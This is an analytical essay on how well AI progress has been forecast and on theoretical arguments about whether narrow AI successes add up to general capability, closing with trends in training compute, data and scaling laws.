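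"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) found no sign of expertise in predicting AI's arrival. The disagreement among experts is strong evidence for this. The similarity between expert and non-expert predictions is weaker evidence, because most of the predictions had not come due by 2012. If people always expect AI in about twenty years, those who say so about twenty years before it arrives will be right. A forecast made in 2010 with a horizon of 16 to 25 years points to 2026 to 2035, which no longer looks foolish.

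The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the collection belonged to some of the same social circles, and forecasts from ordinary machine-learning researchers might have given quite different dates.

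Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts. People are fairly good at predicting the results of steady work, such as the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Their example of a problem needing new ideas was the Riemann hypothesis. They noted that its age suggested it would not be solved soon, but it was solved 14 years later. AI may need new ideas as well as steady work, and in that case a forecaster doesn't even know which ideas are missing.

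### Go

Forecasts about Go were too pessimistic, the opposite of the error in forecasts about chess. In 1997, two months after Deep Blue's victory, *The New York Times* carried the view that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at Go (quoted in Wei, *Notch one more for computers*). Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written game programs since the 1980s, once thought it wouldn't happen in his lifetime. He had changed his mind by the time of IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published about two years before AlphaGo's success. But after AlphaGo beat the European champion, he still told Scientific American, wrongly, that Lee Sedol would beat it.

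Writers often say that AlphaGo arrived ten years before experts expected it, but Brundage objected in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of the match with Lee, that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go. The best-known survey of machine-learning researchers, AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, can't show what experts expected before the match, because it first appeared in June 2016, three months after Lee's defeat.

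There are only a few individual forecasts of when a program would beat the best human players at Go. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in 2014 that it was perhaps ten years off. In 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs in 2011 and got a date of 2015, one year too early. The pessimists relied mostly on intuition. No one could have predicted from the trend that Google would put 15 to 20 people and nearly 2,000 processors on a problem that only very small teams had worked on before.

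*June 2012: 0/33 Turing Award winners predict computers* describes a show of hands at a conference in June 2012 for Alan Turing's centenary. A moderator asked when computers would master Go, counting down from 100 years in steps of ten. Only one audience member predicted less than ten years, and he was right. The vote is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many people never raised a hand, and people seem to have been unsure whether "50 years" meant within 50 years or about 50 years from then. Ken Thompson, a computer-chess pioneer, had also just warned them against optimism. He recalled that at a computer chess championship around 1980, nearly everyone else had expected a machine champion far too soon. His own forecast, 2011, was 14 years too late.

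### The MATH benchmark and the Mathematical Olympiad

Forecasts from the 2020s are better evidence, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and asked for probabilities. In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had helped to create, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters had expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%. That was close to the roughly 52% they had forecast for June 2025, three years later, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold.

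The size of the miss was partly luck. Google released the 50.3% result, from a model named Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the same forecasters would have been a little too optimistic. Extending the past trend, which helped with Go, would not have helped here because the score jumped by more than 40 points at once. Forecasters also overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

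Some forecasters did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the best MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, close to the middle of the range he had published a year before. The public forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. The professionals at Hypermind again set their range too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. Two benchmarks over one year are limited evidence, but they suggest that forecasters can correct for a recent surprise.

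The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

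These forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. But the four AI results all depended on progress in language models, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

### Is there a pattern?

A tempting summary is that specific tasks fall earlier than expected while general ability takes longer. The dated forecasts only partly fit it.

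| Forecast | Made in | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1957 | By 1967 | 1997 |
| A computer beats the best Go players (Yamashita) | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
| A computer beats the best Go players (Coulom) | 2014 | About 2024 | 2016 |
| AI folds laundry as well as the best humans | 2016 | Mid-2021 | Not by 2023 |
| AI writes simple Python programs | 2016 | 2026 | 2021 |
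| Best score on MATH in June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Olympiad gold standard by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 |

Simon's forecast for chess was thirty years too early, even though chess is a specific task. Before about 1980, the recorded forecasts were too optimistic about both specific and general abilities. Underestimates became common only in the last decade or so, mainly for language, code and mathematics. The laundry and Python dates from the 2016 survey of researchers, as reported in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, suggest that the kind of task affects forecast accuracy more than how specific the task is.

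Levermore (2023), writing for Rethink Priorities, scored that survey's predictions for individual milestones and came to a similar view. Milestones in text generation and coding had come sooner than the researchers predicted, while those in game playing and robotics had come later. The researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, was 0.21. A perfect score is 0, and they would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse, by answering 50% every time. Levermore nevertheless thought they had been roughly right about which areas would move fastest, so the order of advances may be easier to predict than their dates.

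The other half of the summary, that people expect general ability too soon, rests on forecasts that a few men made between 1957 and 1970. Most later forecasts of human-level AI named dates that have not yet arrived. People also remember the forecasts that missed badly. The MATH benchmark became a standard example of surprising progress, while hardly anyone mentions the image classifiers.

### Surveys and timelines up to late 2026

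Later surveys of researchers had larger samples, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated), the date for a 50% chance of human-level AI in the 2016 survey ranged from 2056 to at least 2106, depending on how the question was framed.

In an October 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the previous version of the survey, conducted a year before. But they put the 50% date for machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. Machines that did every task better should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Many respondents probably pictured different things when they read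 "task" and "occupation".

The superforecasters of 2022 also gave very different forecasts depending on how AI was defined, so their dates mean little without the definitions. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform society to a comparable degree.

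All these surveys also predate the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026, and the people now giving the shortest timelines often run AI companies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was five to eight years away. In October *The Free Press Journal* reported that he now expected it in two to three years. The February range ran from 2031 to 2034 and the October one ends in 2029, so they don't overlap. Hassabis sees unreleased systems that outsiders don't, which may justify the change, but he also has a commercial interest in AGI seeming close. Either way, the February range was too narrow when he gave it, since he abandoned it within eight months.

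## Theoretical arguments about narrow success and general capability

Forecasters mostly gave dates for general AI and seldom explained why success at some tasks should lead to success at the rest. Philosophers, roboticists and computer scientists have argued about that link directly since the 1960s. Their arguments show which premises a conclusion depends on, though they can't establish what a particular model can do. Some of the older arguments are specific enough to compare with what has happened since.

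### The first-step fallacy

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a review of the field for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that AI's early successes were steps toward general intelligence. He found that research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with a dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulties. For example, Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960, about three years after Simon forecast that a machine would become world champion.

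Dreyfus thought that researchers persisted because they saw intelligence as a continuum, on which any improvement brought their programs closer to human ability. He compared them to someone climbing the last branches of a tree in the hope of reaching the moon. He proposed replacing the continuum with four separate kinds of activity, each with its own prospects for automation.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | Prospects for digital computers, according to Dreyfus | What happened |
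|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Good | Largely achieved by 1965 |
| Simple formal | Draughts, nim, reading typed pages | Good | A program solved draughts completely in 2007 |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems with no mechanical method of proof | Slight | Chess in 1997, Go in 2016; in 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis |
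| Non-formal | Riddles, real translation, recognising distorted patterns | None | Neural networks now translate and recognise images |

Dreyfus was pessimistic about machine chess and translation because he thought digital computers could not have three abilities that people use. A chess player notices an interesting part of the board before counting out any moves. Someone solving a problem can distinguish its essential features from the accidental ones. A listener makes the meaning of a word only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus argued that a machine limited to discrete, unambiguous data could do none of this, so real progress would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort".

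Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, since all the successes in the table relied on them. He had himself recommended comparing promises with results. Seymour Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968) attacked him early, after a program written at MIT had beaten him at chess.

Dreyfus was closer to the truth about methods. The hand-written rules and pruned searches of 1965 never produced good translation. He quoted Claude Shannon's guess that such problems needed a machine whose parts did not carry out simple, easily described functions. That fairly describes a neural network, even though the network runs as a program on an ordinary computer. The comparison with alchemy in Dreyfus's title allows for success by a different method. As he pointed out, people eventually made gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy and learned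 about the nucleus.

The term "first-step fallacy" comes from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) blamed four fallacies for AI's cycles of optimism and disappointment. The first was the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. She noted that people had hailed Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as steps towards general intelligence. She and Dreyfus both saw common sense as the usual obstacle.

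Of her three examples, Deep Blue and Watson led to little that was more general, but GPT-3's successors can do far more kinds of task than it could. They use the same basic method on a larger scale, with further training.

A success is evidence that a method leads to general capability only if the success would have been less likely if the method did not. Suppose someone gives even odds that a method is general. A victory at chess is about as likely whether or not the method is general, so the odds should stay even. But if one trained network improves at a hundred unrelated tasks at once, and this is four times as likely for a general method as for a narrow one, the odds should rise to four to one. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why the fallacy is a good objection to conclusions drawn from single tasks and a weaker one to conclusions drawn from success across many tasks.

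In her 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell gives more weight to how skills are related than to how many there are. She writes that having one skill often predicts having similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on word problems when an irrelevant remark was added, such as that five of the kiwis a boy picked were a bit smaller than average. Mitchell also describes a 2018 network that classified skin lesions accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler.

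These cases support a more specific claim than Dreyfus's. If a system gets its answers by a shortcut, a statistical regularity that happens to work on the test, it will fail on tasks where that regularity is missing. This is hard to dispute, but the kiwi results come from models of 2025 or earlier, and the argument doesn't show that shortcuts must survive more varied training. For example, a network can't rely on a ruler in the photo if it must also learn to classify lesions photographed without one.

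### Moravec's paradox

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is people's tendency to assume that tasks they find easy are inherently easy. The best-known counterexample is Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to bring computers up to adult level at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

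He explained this by evolution. Natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for about a billion years, giving the brain an efficient and mostly unconscious apparatus for both. Abstract reasoning takes people effort because it is so recent that they have little special apparatus for it. The effort a task takes people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it really is. A programmer has to recreate all of the inherited apparatus from scratch.

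If this is right, an AI system's success at tasks people find hard is only weak evidence that it can do what toddlers can. A strong human chess player can also recognise her own coat and put it on, but we can't assume that a chess program can do either.

The explanation also implies that machines should master skills roughly from youngest to oldest, starting with arithmetic and algebra, then language, and finally vision and movement. Arithmetic and chess did come early, and robots still lack human dexterity. But networks could label photographs well by about 2015, a decade before any model did research mathematics, even though sight is hundreds of millions of years older than algebra.

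Mitchell's list has a similar weakness. In 2021 she listed solving complex mathematical problems as relatively easy for machines, and conversation as one of the hardest tasks. That year the best language model solved about 7% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, and two years later millions of people were talking with ChatGPT.

How quickly people can do a task is an unreliable guide to whether AI can do it. Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher, wrote in 2016 that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. Recognising a face fits this rule, but catching a cup as it slides off a table also takes less than a second and is harder to automate.

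Part of the paradox probably comes from which examples people remember. A computer that multiplies huge numbers but can't tie a shoelace is memorable. People rarely mention tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as sorting a short list of names, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If only the surprising examples are counted, the tasks that are hard for humans will be easy for machines and vice versa, whether or not that pattern holds across all tasks.

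Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, accepts the evolutionary explanation for only some skills. He told Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that evolution may well have given people a head start in vision, hearing and movement. It probably did not for mathematics and programming, which hardly existed until recently, yet people learn those reliably too. He takes this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning.

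The supply of training data explains the order in which AI acquired skills at least as well as evolution does. The web holds billions of photographs but almost no records of what fingers feel while buttoning a shirt. On this account, improving dexterity requires collecting or simulating the right data, and progress might then be as fast as it was in language. Moravec's paradox is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for machines by how hard it is for people, but it doesn't show that physical skills will stay out of reach.

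### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some writers cite a theorem David Wolpert published in 1996 as proof that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates the theorem for programs that learn to sort things into two classes. In this version, every such program averages 50% accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, across all possible ways of assigning the classes.

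A small example shows why. Each of three inputs, A, B and C, has the label 0 or 1, so there are eight possible labelings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner always guesses B's label, and another always guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier's guess for C | Contrary learner's guess for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
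| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, right | 1, wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, wrong | 1, right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, wrong | 0, right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, right | 0, wrong |

Each learner is right about C in four of the eight labelings, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever labels A and B have, exactly two labelings fit them, one with C as 0 and one with C as 1, so any guess about C is right for one and wrong for the other. The same argument applies with a million inputs.

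But the average gives all eight labelings equal weight, and in the real world they aren't equally likely. Suppose A, B and C are three rising temperatures and the label records whether a block of some material is solid. The label can change at most once from A to C, which rules out 0-1-0 and 1-0-1. The copier is right in four of the remaining six labelings, or 67%, and the contrary learner is right in two.

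Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems generally have structure of this sort. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be much shorter than the list itself. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits, so a random labeling will almost never contain a pattern worth learning.

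Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels in real datasets to show that they have structure that random labels lack. Sending 10,000 yes-or-no labels normally takes 10,000 bits. If a trained network gives every correct label a probability of 90%, a suitable code needs only about 0.15 bits per label, or 1,500 bits in all, plus a description of the network. If the total is much less than 10,000 bits, the labels must have structure. Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed the labels for photographs and for most of the tables of data they tried.

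Researchers arranged tables of data about advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were pictures, and trained a network designed for images on them. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures were unrelated, but the network still learned well enough for the researchers to prove a useful limit on its errors on new data.

This means the theorem no longer works as an argument against general learners, since nobody needs a program that works on patternless data. It is much weaker evidence that skills add up. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a method of learning can be general, but a general method can still produce narrow systems, as with AlphaZero. Clicks and delays may both be simple in the technical sense even if knowing about clicks doesn't help predict delays.

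### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) instead concludes from the theorem that anything that learns must start with assumptions. People are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects, small numbers of things, and agents with goals, which helps them learn what people need to learn. Human intelligence is itself specialised in this sense. Chollet therefore rejects any universal scale of intelligence and ties his measure to a chosen range of tasks.

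Chollet's main distinction is between skill and how efficiently a system acquires it. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. A high score therefore shows how well the system does that task, but little about how it would do on another. The inference is safer for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. Chollet would attribute the intelligence behind Deep Blue to its engineers. He thinks people who complain that the goalposts move whenever a machine masters a new task have confused the process of intelligence with its product.

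Chollet turns this into a formula, which in simplified form is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

He defines the terms by the lengths of programs, as in Kolmogorov complexity. Start from the shortest program that does the task well enough.

- *Priors* are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies before training.
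- *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale. A slow learner that needs to see the same thing many times accumulates more of it.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the share of the program still missing, given the system's initial state and the simplest program that handled the training cases. If that simple program also does well on the test, the difficulty is zero.

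The full version also weights each task by how much people value it and averages over a system's possible courses of training.

Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, starting with priors of 0.1. One needs an experience of 0.4, so its score is (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The other needs an experience of 2.4, so its score is (1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2. A benchmark that records only final skill would rank them equally.

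No one can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program for a task. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct definition. He designed the ARC puzzles (now ARC-AGI) as a practical substitute.

Sutskever's main complaint about current models is that they learn inefficiently. They "generalize dramatically worse than people", he told Patel in November 2025. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more to train them on.

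The comparison with people depends on what counts as experience. A model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. But if pretraining is the counterpart of evolution, as Patel suggested, it belongs with the priors, and the fair comparison begins when a finished model is given something new to learn. Moving information from experience to priors doesn't change Chollet's total, which adds the two together. It would matter a great deal to an employer, because neither evolution nor pretraining has to be repeated each time someone learns a new procedure. Sutskever replied that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. That was his impression of models that are now a year old, and he didn't quantify it.

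Critics have also questioned the definition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes it but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet tests it too narrowly, since a benchmark of abstract puzzles may only measure aptitude for such puzzles. Another problem is that a system that has stopped learning can still be very capable. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) accounts for this by separately measuring the useful structure a system has accumulated and how efficiently it uses energy to gain more. Under this approach, a deployed model that no longer learns has zero acquisition efficiency, "not zero intelligence".

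Chollet is right that skill at known tasks doesn't establish an ability to learn new ones. This matters less in practice if developers can train systems in new skills quickly and cheaply, because even an inefficient learner may then end up able to do most of the work that people want done. It would be at a disadvantage mainly where nobody can train it in advance, for example on a company's unwritten habits or a disease that appeared last month.

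### The bitter lesson and predicting text

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation" eventually work best. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, and the program improves but then levels off. A simpler method based on search or learning then overtakes it because computing has become much cheaper. The lesson is bitter because researchers worked hard to gather that knowledge and found it satisfying to use.

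DeepMind's game players fit the pattern, since each version from AlphaGo to MuZero needed less human knowledge than the last. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. The designers of image-recognition networks, for example, built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it shifts across the picture. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025), the economist Brad DeLong accepts that compute and general methods keep winning, but asks what range of problems this holds for.

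Even if Sutton is entirely right, his lesson is about methods, not the systems they produce. Extending it to general capability requires the further premise that some single training task exercises many abilities at once. Many researchers think predicting text is such a task. In a 2023 interview quoted by The Yale Review, Sutskever said that a network learning to predict text accurately is "learning a world model".

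The reasoning is that text records the results of processes outside it. Keeping track of the board helps predict the next move in the written record of a chess game. Following a proof helps predict how it ends, and knowing what a character wants helps predict what she says next. People have written about almost everything, so training a network to get steadily better at predicting text favors thousands of abilities that nobody listed in advance. This argument explains GPT-3's breadth better than anything in Dreyfus or Moravec.

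The argument that better prediction brings more abilities is fully convincing only for a perfect predictor, and real models are imperfect. The usual training error for a word, in bits, is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual word. Suppose only one word in a 1,000-word solution depends on the crucial step of reasoning, and a model predicts every other word as well as possible but can only guess between two options for that one. The guess adds one bit of error, which raises the average by 0.001 bits per word. A model can therefore come very close to the best possible score without being able to do the reasoning, and training puts little pressure on it to learn how until easier gains have run out. The theory is a reason to expect more abilities as prediction improves, but it can't be used to predict which will come next or when.

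In a 2022 essay, Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Mitchell agrees, arguing in The Yale Review that people, unlike language models, have bodies, seek out information instead of waiting for it, and care about the results of their actions. She grants that language contains an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds, but sees the odd errors of language models as a sign that their internal models of the world are unlike ours.

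The workshop report *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) cautiously supports the argument about bodies. It says that treating embodiment as a quirk of human design would be too hasty, since any generally intelligent system might need something like it to some degree. That leaves open how much is necessary. AI's progress in writing proofs and programs, which are made of symbols, suggests that those tasks don't require a body. LeCun's objection is more persuasive for plumbing or nursing, but it is hard to test now because developers no longer train their leading models on text alone.

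Sutskever, who did much to make large-scale prediction the standard approach, raised a further difficulty. He told Patel that with pretraining, developers could use all the available data, and the model improved at everything more or less uniformly. With reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what the model will practise. He had heard that every company has teams producing new practice environments, and he suspected that they take their ideas from the benchmarks on which they want to look good. To that extent, people are again choosing which subjects the model is trained on, and it acquires some of its skills one at a time.

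### Many services without one general agent

The arguments so far mostly concern whether a single system could become general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that general capability might not require such a system. He described comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some would develop new services, and together they could do, or soon learn to do, practically anything, though none would be a general agent with its own goals.

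Suppose a company wants to inspect solar panels for cracks and no existing service does this. A planning service breaks the request into parts. A development service gathers pictures of damaged panels, trains a classifier on them, tests it and adds it to the catalogue of services. The classifier does only one task, like Deep Blue, and the development service can build classifiers but can't write a contract or plan a holiday. Yet to the company, the services together look like a single general system that provided something new on request.

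This is sound as a claim about what is possible. A national economy makes aeroplanes, symphonies and vaccines, though nobody in it can do more than a small fraction of the work. But the people in an economy notice when an order makes no sense and ask about it, and narrow services would need some replacement for that. A thousand services have 499,500 possible pairings, and any pair may interpret a piece of data differently. In Epoch's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low and later misinterpreted the consequences as a finding. Two separate services could make the same mistake even more easily, since the one that interprets the results might never receive information about who had set the limit.

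Drexler, like Chollet, distinguishes between learning and competence, and by Chollet's definition the intelligence would be in the development service. A critic could reply that the development service would then need general ability. Drexler answers that it can also be a collection of bounded services, for gathering data, choosing a design, training and testing. That works for detecting cracks in solar panels, because people already know what a crack looks like. It is less clear that it works when the hard part is finding out what the customer wants.

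Developers have so far trained a few general-purpose models and used them for everything, which differs from the route Drexler described and is roughly what one would expect from Sutton's lesson. Yet these models can also write and run a small program for a task instead of doing the task themselves, which makes them services that build other services. People built the earlier narrow systems, and each new subject took them a great deal of labour, even with MYCIN's reusable reasoning program. Whether narrow systems can add up to general capability in the way Drexler described depends on how much that labour shrinks.

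### Predictions on which the arguments differ

Some of these disagreements are about words, such as whether a very skilled system that learns slowly should be called intelligent. Others imply different results in tests that someone could run.

| What to observe | Result if narrow successes add up | Result if they don't | Main source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other subjects, after extra training in mathematics and code | Clear improvement | Little change outside closely related subjects | Sutskever's two students |
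| Practice needed for each new skill | Falls as the system gets broader | Stays about the same | Chollet's efficiency |
| Familiar problems with irrelevant changes | Changes matter less in each generation of models | New kinds of change keep causing failures | Mitchell's shortcuts |
| Physical skills, once data are plentiful | Improve about as fast as language did | Still lag far behind | Moravec's paradox |
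| An unfamiliar job for a collection of services | The services build and connect what is missing | People have to specify and connect the parts | Drexler's services |

The table omits the no-free-lunch theorem because it doesn't affect any of these results. It also omits Sutton's lesson, because his claim about methods would be right whether more compute produced a system that learns new things easily or one that has merely practised nearly everything.

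High scores in many subjects don't show whether a model has a general ability to learn or only many separate skills. Scores that rise together don't show this either, since developers may have trained the model in all the subjects at once. A better test is how much practice a model needs to learn a new skill. Suppose a model needs 10,000 examples to learn one company's accounting rules. If its successor needs 5,000 to learn the rules of a comparable but unfamiliar company, and the next model needs 500, breadth is turning into an ability to learn. If the number stays near 10,000 while the models master more subjects, Chollet's description of AI as a lot of different skills would still be accurate.

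## Measurements of compute, data and performance

### ImageNet and AlexNet

In 2007 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, set out to collect 1,000 photographs of every kind of object, from violins to German shepherds. She found people to label them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service that pays for very small tasks. The database, ImageNet, came out in 2009 and eventually held more than 14 million photographs. It had seemed uselessly large, according to The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?*

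The annual ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million photographs, in 1,000 categories, for training. Each program then named five categories for each new photograph, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category wasn't among them. The winners' error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In 2015 a much deeper network from Microsoft reached 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 of the test photographs himself for comparison, got about 5% wrong.

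AlexNet had 60 million parameters, and its designers trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Besides more data and faster chips, they had recent techniques, such as randomly switching off half the neurons during parts of the training so that the network couldn't depend on any small group of them. Their paper gives a rough idea of how much extra data helped. Averaging the answers of five networks gave an error of 16.4%. Adding two more that had first trained on the full ImageNet lowered it to 15.3%, though some of that gain probably came from averaging more networks.

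ImageNet supplied both plentiful data and an answer key, since every photograph came with a label. The ImageNet contest therefore can't show which mattered more, and the same problem arises with code and mathematics today. Success in the contest was also a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar images. The Straits Times describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers showed a leading network pure static, and it identified a robin with more than 99.5% certainty.

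### How fast compute and data have grown

Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Epoch AI estimates that training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and that training GPT-3 eight years later took about 3 × 10²³, roughly 600,000 times as many. That is an average increase of about fivefold a year. Epoch found in 2024 that training compute for leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

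Until 2025, each new GPT model used very roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that trend. It used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. One reason was a shortage of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. Another was that developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than pretraining a bigger one.

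Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning, though a commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models may have used more. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. Growth of even fourfold a year would have brought a leading model to over 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026, so some of the best models of 2026 used less than a tenth of what the old trend implied.

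Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, total installed capacity will eventually grow at nearly the same rate. Much of this capacity runs finished models for customers, and some is used for experiments, so it can grow quickly while the largest single training run does not.

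Training data has grown too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025, an increase of about 2.6-fold a year. Human-written text can't sustain this growth for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use them all between 2026 and 2032 if the trend continued. Developers increasingly supplement this text with synthetic data generated by models.

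### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more parameters and data. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results. It carries the name of Chinchilla, a model they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

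- *L* is the loss, the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, with *p* again the probability given to the right one.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from having seen a limited amount of text.

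The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) read the data off one of the paper's graphs and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The paper's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. Their corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

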